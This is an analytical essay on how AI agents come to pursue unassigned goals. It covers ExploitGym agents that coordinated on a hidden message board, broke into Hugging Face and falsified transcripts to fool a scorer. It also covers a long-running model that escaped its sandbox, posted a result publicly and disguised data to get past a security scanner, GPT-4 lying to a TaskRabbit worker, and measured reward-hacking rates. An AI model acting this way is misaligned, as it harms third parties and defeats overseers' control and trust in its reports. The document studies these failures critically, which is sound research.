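A hyperagent can change how it does its task, how it looks for improvements and what it records about them. Such a system has arguably begun to set its own ends, because it decides which changes count as promising. Its memory from the paper-review runs offers some support for this. The system noted that the agent from round 55 had the best accuracy, at 63 percent, but was "too harsh" because it accepted only 25 percent of papers. It favored the round 64 agent, which was slightly less accurate but more balanced, accepting 53 percent.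 A later entry set a target of rejecting 55 to 65 percent of papers, although the researchers had not asked for any particular rejection rate.

The rejection rate looks more like an intermediate goal than a new end. The same entry includes a target of 62 to 64 percent accuracy and a plan to combine one agent's careful criticism with the other's balance. An agent that rejects nearly every paper may do well on one sample and badly on the next, so aiming for balance is a sensible way to pursue accuracy. The system also changed its approach when accuracy fell. Better evidence of a new end would be a hyperagent that kept its preferred rejection rate after repeated results showed that a different rate was more accurate.

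The fixed evaluator also limits how far such a preference could spread. A meta agent may favor balance for any reason, but the system chooses parents by their measured scores, so a preference that lowered those scores would tend to be passed to fewer descendants. As with parasitism in Tierra, the trait survives only while it contributes to what selection favors. Changing the method of improvement therefore does not by itself change what the system selects for, as long as the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents stay the same.

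Selection doesn't protect qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure. If two agents solve the same number of tasks but one writes less secure code, selection doesn't favor the more secure one. Over many rounds, the agents could drift towards insecure code without anyone having rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a self-modification loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark left out something important. Drift towards insecure code would be a serious fault, but it would not by itself show that the agents were pursuing insecurity as a goal.

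The answer would be different if agents could change the evaluator. An agent that rewrote the benchmark to reward longer programs would change what selection favors, and in that sense the end itself. Zhang and colleagues propose letting future systems modify their own evaluation, and have already run preliminary experiments in which hyperagents modify the rule for choosing parents. That rule determines how much an agent's score affects its chance of becoming a parent, though not the score itself. An agent that could edit the rule might favor its own descendants regardless of how well they performed, and the benchmark would then no longer determine which agents were selected, even though it hadn't changed.

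## Long-running research and test agents in 2026

By mid-2026, a single agent could work on one task for several days. That gives it time to exhaust the obvious approaches and try others. Each new approach may need its own preparations, so the agent has more opportunity to adopt intermediate goals that nobody assigned. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning, and outside researchers used it to work out much of how the agents got from the assigned task to the intrusion.

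### The test and the message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent had to attack one program in a closed test environment and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, only attacks using the specified vulnerability counted. From July 7, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another and from the internet.

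Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to message one another through an internal service that supplied software packages. By July 13, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the intrusion, in which agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data. Around 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

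The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part in it. METR's transcripts came mainly from a search for agents that had used the board, so they are weak evidence of how the other agents behaved.

### From an impossible task to the scorer

One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had to exploit a bug whose output the target program discarded. After several hours it concluded that this was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same package service, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

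Many agents were in the same position. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited with the specified vulnerability. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some may be solvable but very hard, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most agents looked for another way because their tasks were impossible.

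The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that they did so within four hours. An agent could then have submitted the flag and received a perfect score. The agents on the board held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in some way other than the intended one. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts.

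Most of the later goals followed from this mistake:

1. OpenAI assigned the task of retrieving a flag through a particular vulnerability.
2. Agents that could not do so tried to get a passing score anyway.
3. They thought this required convincing the scorer that the flag had come from the right place.
4. To convince it, they wanted to know how it worked.
5. They hoped to learn that from records of other runs, and believed that private datasets on Hugging Face might contain some.
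6. To reach those datasets, they needed access to Hugging Face.

The third to sixth steps are ordinary intermediate goals, since each serves the one before it. The second step is reward hacking, because the agents dropped what OpenAI had asked for and pursued only the score meant to measure it. Everything after that is fairly sensible planning based on a false belief about the scorer.

METR had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

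| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate because an agent might seek a record of another run for either purpose.

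In early press coverage, The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the episode as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR's account fits the transcripts better, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal. OpenAI's account is more incomplete than wrong, because 89 of the 100 agents were also looking for solutions or records.

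By the time hundreds of agents had joined the attack, their involvement often had little connection to any particular task. METR found that many had no clear account of how the attack would help and were looking for anything interesting. Some sought credentials and computing infrastructure in case these proved useful. Bostrom predicted that very capable agents would have this kind of goal.

A simpler explanation is that the agents in July may have been repeating behavior that had often been rewarded in training. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for solving tasks in ways its designers had not intended. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gained control of the system and changed the time there, and it was rewarded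 for the result. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs. The agents in July may also have worked out that access would be useful, and their transcripts do not show which mattered more.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions, so a missing rule cannot explain the attack. METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

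A few agents showed some restraint. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another, which had helped lead the intrusion, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, the manipulation of a person to gain access. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

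Some of the work on the board could not help the agents that did it. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that set up a test of the scorer would never see the result, although the others would. Other volunteers tried to bring down their own target programs, knowing they would probably fail their task if the program did not come back. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruit still had a very large budget and hesitated, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

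Helping other agents is the best candidate in the episode for a new goal pursued for its own sake. It was not a means to the volunteer's own task, and several agents described what they were doing as altruistic. METR also noticed no agents trying to benefit from the board's work without doing their share.

But the same quotation suggests a difficulty, because many volunteers believed they had already failed. They had seen the flag by an illegitimate route and thought the scorer would penalize them for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment would raise the chance of success of each of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.3 successes. An agent that cares about the whole group should volunteer if its own chance of success is below 30 percent. An agent that cares only about its own task should refuse unless its chance is zero, in which case it has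 nothing to lose and a little persuasion might be enough. Volunteers who think they have no chance are therefore weak evidence for either description. The behavior of the agent that first proposed testing the scorer this way is more telling. It built a version of the test for its own submission, decided the risk to its task was too high, and deleted the test minutes before submitting.

Training could also have produced the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and found that some had also learned to cooperate through improvised channels. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI trained the internal model while this earlier board of notes existed, and says that training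 reinforced the use of improvised channels.

Some agents may have mistaken one another's messages for instructions. A successor to PHASEONE10841, with the same task and a much larger budget, sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. No human had assigned these goals, but they reached the agents in much the same way as a user's assignment would.

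Training had thus rewarded cooperation, and the record does not establish that any agent valued it for its own sake. A better test would give an agent a task it could solve and a request from another agent that could never return the favor. Granting the request would make the first agent fail its task. Nobody outside OpenAI could run such a test on the model that drove the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated the model and restricted research access to it.

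### What METR could not determine

METR therefore had to rely on records. It could read what an agent wrote before joining the attack, but could not rerun the agent with a solvable task, without the message board, or with different instructions to see which of these changes affected its behavior.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and mostly to the week of July 7 to 13. This scope excluded three questions that bear directly on the agents' goals: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI's technical report includes evidence on how the behavior arose, but METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

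The amount of material caused another problem. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had written an innocuous description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

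Some transcripts were unreliable because the agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. METR found at least 96 such transcripts, over 7 percent. All the examples it found were small and obvious tests. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while planning to disguise their actions. This makes their stated motives somewhat more believable but doesn't prove them.

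It is also unclear how the agents' plans would have ended. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every major coordinator METR had identified in the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' main motive, which is some evidence that the arrangement left it room to disagree.

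### Long runs and a result posted to GitHub

OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the message board. Longer runs could have this effect without changing an agent's goals, because they give it more chances to act. For example, if an agent had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of trying a forbidden route in any given hour, the chance that it would do so at least once would be 1 percent after an hour and 1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52 percent after three days. A short test can therefore miss a tendency that a long run will probably reveal.

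OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case with a much simpler chain of goals, involving an internal model built to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment and posted the result on GitHub.

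Nobody had assigned the model the intermediate goal of getting out, but it had been instructed to post the result to GitHub. That instruction conflicted with another, and the model followed the wrong one. Earlier models had also tried to post the result but gave up when they could not get out, so the new model differed mainly in how long it persisted.

The model may also have forgotten the restriction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits. Both instructions should appear in the model's reasoning shortly before the post if it weighed them and preferred the contest's, but the restriction should not appear there if the model had forgotten it. OpenAI's account does not include that part of the transcript.

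A second incident involving the same model looks more like the July attack. The model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to recover them. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. Conflicting instructions don't explain this behavior, though the disclosure suggests the model wasn't planning to deceive the user.

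OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole run, because each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

The setting also had a large effect on the ExploitGym agents. OpenAI had tested them without its usual safeguards to measure their full capability. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds up, these agents broke into systems readily under certain conditions, but did not pursue break-ins as a goal regardless of their instructions. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and METR did not examine them.

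### Agents assigned to do research

Unlike ExploitGym's agents, agents that do research often have neither a narrow task nor an automatic score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that has not yet appeared, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders know the question far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

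The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing time. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and an author who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Still, the result distinguishes the ability to do the engineering from the ability to make progress on a research question, which are easy to confuse when an agent produces a finished manuscript, as the AI Scientist did.

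Shadow evaluations grade the research an agent produces, so a low grade could equally come from an agent that spent six days on the assigned question or one that drifted away from it. The design does remove one incentive that was important in July, because there is no automatic scorer to reverse-engineer. To get a better grade illegitimately, an agent would have to mislead an expert.

Agents did much better when the goal was measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in a language model. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's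 scores on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, at least on failures that benchmarks already measure well. This is compatible with the poor results in the shadow evaluations, where the work included deciding what would count as progress.

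An agent can also exploit a measurable goal. If a sycophancy benchmark counted only how often a model agreed with users' false statements, a model trained to disagree with everything would score perfectly but be useless. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations designed to expose misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over, so it is unlikely that the agents had merely found a weakness in the original benchmarks.

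These checks concern the models the agents trained, but an agent can break rules while developing a sound method. OpenAI's long-running model did this in the NanoGPT contest, where it posted a result it should not have. The result was a real improvement, and by the time OpenAI withdrew it, which it did quickly, other participants had seen it and used it to set a series of new records.

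## How far collected anecdotes support general claims

Many of the cases described so far became widely known through two collections of researchers' stories, published in 2018 and 2026. The collections are good evidence that the behavior occurred, but both also contain broader claims. Lehman and colleagues write that the number and variety of their examples suggest surprise is common in digital evolution. Dharna and colleagues claim that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox, "it will do so". To support claims like these, a researcher would also need to know how many systems could have behaved in these ways but did not.

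### How the researchers made the two collections

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The scientists who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became coauthors. One aim was to persuade biologists that evolution in a computer is creative and not "only a simulation", so uneventful experiments would have been of little use.

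Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They posted the request on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who they thought had a suitable story or who had already told them one. Of the 26 anecdotes they published, 16 were new and 10 came from public sources such as papers and interviews.

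The second collection mostly leaves out staged demonstrations, in which researchers set up a test to see whether a model will, for example, blackmail someone. Most of the behavior it describes therefore came up while people were trying to do something else, which makes that behavior better evidence about ordinary research. However, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

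One well-documented case is enough to show that a behavior can occur, and similar cases from different methods show that it does not depend on one algorithm. Sims's evolved creatures fell over to gain speed, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks in a two-dimensional simulation. Learning agents have also exploited other kinds of flaw. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the game Doom, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting. Agents meant to fight battles in StarCraft II ran outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then fought for them, and their rewards rose as if they were learning to fight.

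Such stories are weaker evidence of how harmful the behavior is. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. The physicists feared this would eventually break it and asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully. Nobody found out whether the machine would have broken, and one case can't show how often other controllers would find a similar strategy.

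### Striking stories and missing runs

People are more likely to remember, submit and publish a striking story than an ordinary one, such as a robot learning to walk normally. Retellings can also leave out the ordinary results within a story. Dharna and colleagues, for example, describe Layzell's search for an oscillator as producing a radio receiver instead, but don't mention that 10 of his 20 runs produced oscillators close to the target frequency.

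A list of incidents is compatible with almost any rate of misbehavior if the total number of runs is unknown. A system that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs will produce about 100 incidents in 10,000 runs, more than both collections contain together. A system that misbehaves in only 0.01 percent of runs will produce about as many in a million runs. The AI Scientist's developers reported that it extended its time limits but not how many times they ran it, so readers cannot tell whether the rate was closer to 1 percent or 0.01 percent. METR could at least compare the number of agents it found on the message board with the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

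A researcher who has never seen a behavior may also be wrong to conclude that it is very rare. If each run has a probability p of producing the behavior, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A researcher who sees no incidents of a behavior in 300 runs can rule out rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but a rate just below that is still possible. If other people then ran the system 10,000 times, they could get nearly 100 incidents.

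This calculation is too optimistic if the runs are not independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover this, but a model that had cheated once was much more likely to cheat again. Some of that difference could arise because some models were more inclined to cheat from the start. Either way, 300 games in 30 sequences of ten are less informative than 300 separate games. In the extreme case, where a model cheats in every game of a sequence or in none, there are only 30 independent observations, and seeing no cheating would be compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 9.5 percent.

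A few of the anecdotes include counts. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex functions evolve. The hardest function, testing whether two numbers are equal, evolved in about half of their populations. In two cases, the line of descent that led to it included a mutation that cut fitness in half. These counts show that the function evolved often but rarely by this route.

Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience surprise. They also note that researchers get better at anticipating what evolution will do as they gain experience. The survey would therefore partly measure the researchers' experience, since two people could run the same experiment and report different amounts of surprise.

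### Hindsight and overlooked results

Hindsight bias may lead readers to wrongly conclude that a more careful designer would not have been surprised. Researchers can also misremember what they expected, especially if they describe an experiment years later. A prediction written down beforehand would show what they expected, but researchers seldom have a reason to write one.

An account of surprising behavior is more convincing if the expectation was specific and the reader can check the reasoning behind it. In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for arrangements of optical equipment that would produce entangled photons. He allowed it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, so he assumed that the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found an arrangement that gave ten. The photons all came from one crystal or all from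 the other, and their crystal of origin became another property that could be entangled. By contrast, the AI Scientist's developers told Dharna and colleagues that they had started with "very few presuppositions", so it is less clear what expectation the system's behavior violated.

Researchers also overlook surprising results. Carole Knibbe noticed that the size of the genomes in her simulation, including their non-coding parts, depended on the mutation rate. She thought this was trivial until she mentioned it to a bioinformatician in a corridor, who told her it was a scoop. Lehman and colleagues could include the story only because of that conversation. Collections therefore miss some surprises, which makes unexpected behavior look rarer than it is, and most uneventful runs, which makes it look more common.

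### The neural network and the tanks

Both collections rely heavily on firsthand accounts, which avoid many of the errors that accumulate in retelling. One of the best-known stories about neural networks has no firsthand account. In a common version, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks in photographs. It did well in the laboratory but failed when the Pentagon tested it. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

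In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the story going back to 1992 and found no primary source. Depending on the version, the network had to distinguish tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The clue it accidentally learned is usually the weather, but in one version it is the angle of the shadows, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said it was how somebody had developed the film. Gwern thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, which would mean that people came to retell a hypothetical failure as a real one.

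Networks do learn from accidental patterns like these, but the tank legend is not evidence that they do, however often people repeat it. *Report 422* in the AI Incident Database is a copy of Gwern's article, filed under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". Anyone who counted the database's entries without reading them would include an event that probably never happened.

Retelling can also make a staged demonstration sound like an accident. In one story, a network distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Gwern traces the story to a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad network to find out whether people would notice the fault.

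### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

Dharna and colleagues include one staged test, which the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In OpenAI's short summary, GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asks them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 claims to have a vision impairment.

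Boing Boing (2023) repeated these steps as an example of what GPT-4 would do to get into a website. Futurism's *No, I'm not a robot* called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control". Vice was more cautious and noted that some details were unclear.

The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* later supplied those details:

1. The researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250.
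2. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by clicking and typing.
3. The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate this to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.
4. The worker solved one CAPTCHA. When GPT-4 needed help with a second, he asked whether it was a robot. It reasoned that it should hide this and make up an excuse, and then invented the vision impairment.
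5. By the time GPT-4 went to enter the second solution, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, although the false name in its instructions may have suggested that it should pass for a person. The researchers thought of hiring somebody and of going back to him for help. They intervened to explore abilities slightly beyond what models could manage alone, which is a reasonable aim, but OpenAI's summary didn't mention their help.

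GPT-4 lied to a worker to achieve a goal the researchers had assigned, but the AI Incident Database classifies the case as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Dharna and colleagues correct the impression that GPT-4 acted alone, but they also write that the incident "proved" GPT-4's competency for social manipulation. One exchange shows that GPT-4 could tell a lie that the worker accepted, but not how reliably it could manipulate people.

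Researchers sometimes attribute intent to much simpler systems. Dharna and colleagues, retelling Ofria's experiment with organisms that played dead, refer to "their understanding of the test", but the organisms did not need to understand it. The wording matters because a system that understood one test might evade a different one immediately, while these organisms would have needed new mutations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes hacking as "addictive", although a model may repeat a cheat simply because its memory contains an example of it working.

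### Measured rates of reward hacking

Since late 2025, several groups have measured reward hacking by giving many models the same tasks and counting how often each model does it. The rates vary greatly, partly because the groups use different tasks and definitions.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Judges decided whether each agent's final submission was reward hacking. In one task, agents frequently read the correct answers to the test set, but the judges were told not to count this as reward hacking unless the final submission used those answers. A stricter definition would have produced a higher rate.

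*SpecBench* (2026) tested three models on Kernel-Bench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, and ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tools and counted exploits such as using leaked information, changing a task's constraints or taking shortcuts aimed at the evaluator.

| Study and tasks | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
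|---|---|---|
| *BAITBENCH*, machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *SpecBench*, Kernel-Bench | 70.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 84.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tasks with tools | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate on Kernel-Bench and the joint lowest, zero, on the tasks with tools. A single figure for how often a model hacks therefore means little without the task and the definition of hacking. Other models found exploits in the same set of tasks with tools, so the zero also counts against the claim that a system will always use an exploit when it can.

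A model can hack less often than others but gain more when it does. In *SpecBench*, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often on Kernel-Bench, but its hacks were the most severe on average. All three models hacked less often on ALE-Bench, though the rates were still substantial.

Judges in *BAITBENCH* ruled that an agent had hacked in 57.1 percent of their decisions, but every task contained a shortcut. If, hypothetically, only 5 percent of ordinary tasks had one, the same tendency would lead to hacking in about 3 percent of tasks (0.05 × 0.571 ≈ 0.029). A developer would need the real percentage to estimate the number of incidents from a benchmark result. To estimate total harm, the developer would also need to know how much harm each incident caused.

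The researchers also told the agents to pay attention to whether their solutions were valid. This reduced the hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 9.5), so a missing instruction accounts for little of the hacking in these tasks. In *SpecBench*, two versions of a prompt asking models to review their own work reduced hacking on Kernel-Bench from 78.5 percent to about 60 percent, while two others did not help.

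### Whether more capable models hack more

*EvilGenie* (2025) compared models' hacking rates with their ability to solve coding problems. It used 145 problems with clear requirements and 9 with ambiguous ones. All the models hacked far more on the ambiguous problems, but those rates are very imprecise because each of the nine problems accounts for 11 percentage points. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less on both kinds of problem. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5, however, had higher rates on the ambiguous problems.

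Several results from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also suggest that stronger models hack less. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks without any exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5 percent and had an exploit rate of 0.9 percent. A stronger model may need shortcuts less often, as seems to have happened with the Minecraft agent that learned to craft items properly.

But *EvilGenie* acknowledges that hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than declined. Suppose models hack only when they cannot solve a task properly. With invented numbers, a weaker model might get stuck on 40 percent of tasks and hack in 10 percent of those cases, for an overall rate of 4 percent. A stronger model might get stuck on 10 percent of tasks and hack in 30 percent of those cases, for an overall rate of 3 percent. The stronger model hacks less often overall, even though it is three times as likely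 to hack when stuck.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers looked for hard coding tasks by measuring how much a model's reward varied between repeated attempts, and they hardened the test environment against cheating. Nearly every frontier model still tried to cheat, on many different problems. Because the tasks were selected for difficulty, the result is weak evidence about easier ones. Some models also identified the setting as a benchmark and continued anyway, and they might behave differently in a real project.

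Greater ability did not prevent hacking in *BAITBENCH* either. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, had the highest hacking rate. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single trend. Stronger models have often hacked less on a fixed set of ordinary tasks, but they still hack frequently when the tasks are hard or contain a convenient shortcut. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks slightly beyond its ability, with the same kinds of shortcut available, and measure how often it hacked instead of reporting failure.

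## Whether limiting a system's goals reduces the risk

Most agents in those benchmarks worked on goals that researchers had assigned. Designers can also limit which goals a system may choose for itself. If IMAGINE's designers had confined their agent to the 256 achievable goals in its grammar, they could have read them all beforehand, deleted any that looked harmful and written a test for each of the rest.

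If an agent's goals come from a fixed list, testing whether it has achieved one can be simple. For example, an agent has achieved "grasp red lion" if it is holding a red lion. Voyager's designers ruled out building tasks because their critic could not check them. A fixed list also gives operators a clear warning sign, because an agent that pursues something else has malfunctioned. If an agent may set itself any goal, its operators have to judge each new one as it appears.

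A fixed list of tasks can still be too long to read. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Reading one every second without stopping would take almost 800 years, so the designers of such a world can only inspect the rules that generate the tasks and a sample of the tasks themselves.

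### Harmless goals and harmful behavior

Inspecting the goals is not enough if a system can pursue a harmless goal in a harmful way. Let G be the set of allowed goals, B(g) the set of behaviors the system might choose in pursuit of goal g, and A the set of acceptable behaviors. The limit on goals is sufficient only if

B(g) ⊆ A for every g in G.

Every behavior the system might choose, for every goal it may set, has to be acceptable. A designer can read the list of goals, G. It is much harder to find out B(g), the behaviors the system might choose for a goal g, because they depend on the system's abilities, training and surroundings, and tests reveal only some of them.

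Deleting a goal from the list, such as "gain access to other computers", also doesn't rule out the behavior, because an agent could still do it as a step towards a goal that remains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Bostrom that even goals that seem harmless can lead agents to pursue survival and power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face adopted harmful intermediate goals even though OpenAI had assigned each of them one narrow task.

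The condition is easier to meet if the system can do little damage whatever it tries. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has 13 possible actions, such as moving ahead, picking something up or opening it. There are 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible sequences of ten actions, which is too many to test, but testing them all is unnecessary if the worst possible result is a broken virtual egg. The agent is safe because its actions can do little harm, so a list of approved goals would add very little.

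### How many harmful goals get past a filter

An agent that invents goals has no complete list to inspect, so its designers might check each goal as the agent proposes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proposed goal in 1,000 is harmful, independently of the others. The probability that 1,000 goals include at least one harmful goal is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of the harmful goals. Only one in 100,000 proposed goals is then both harmful and missed by the filter, and the probability that at least one harmful goal gets through in 1,000 proposals falls to about 1 percent. But if the system proposes 100,000 goals, the probability is 63 percent again. To keep it at 1 percent for that many goals, the filter would have to catch 99.99 percent of the harmful ones.

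The calculation changes if the goals are not independent, as can happen when an agent proposes many variations on one idea. Suppose the original 1,000 goals come in ten families of 100, and each family has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being entirely harmful and is otherwise entirely harmless. Without a filter, the average number of harmful goals is still one, but the probability of at least one falls to about 1 percent, and if one appears, the other 99 in its family are harmful too.

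Two filters may also make related mistakes. If each caught 99 percent of harmful goals and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 99.99 percent. But two copies of the same language model would probably miss many of the same goals, so the second copy might add almost nothing.

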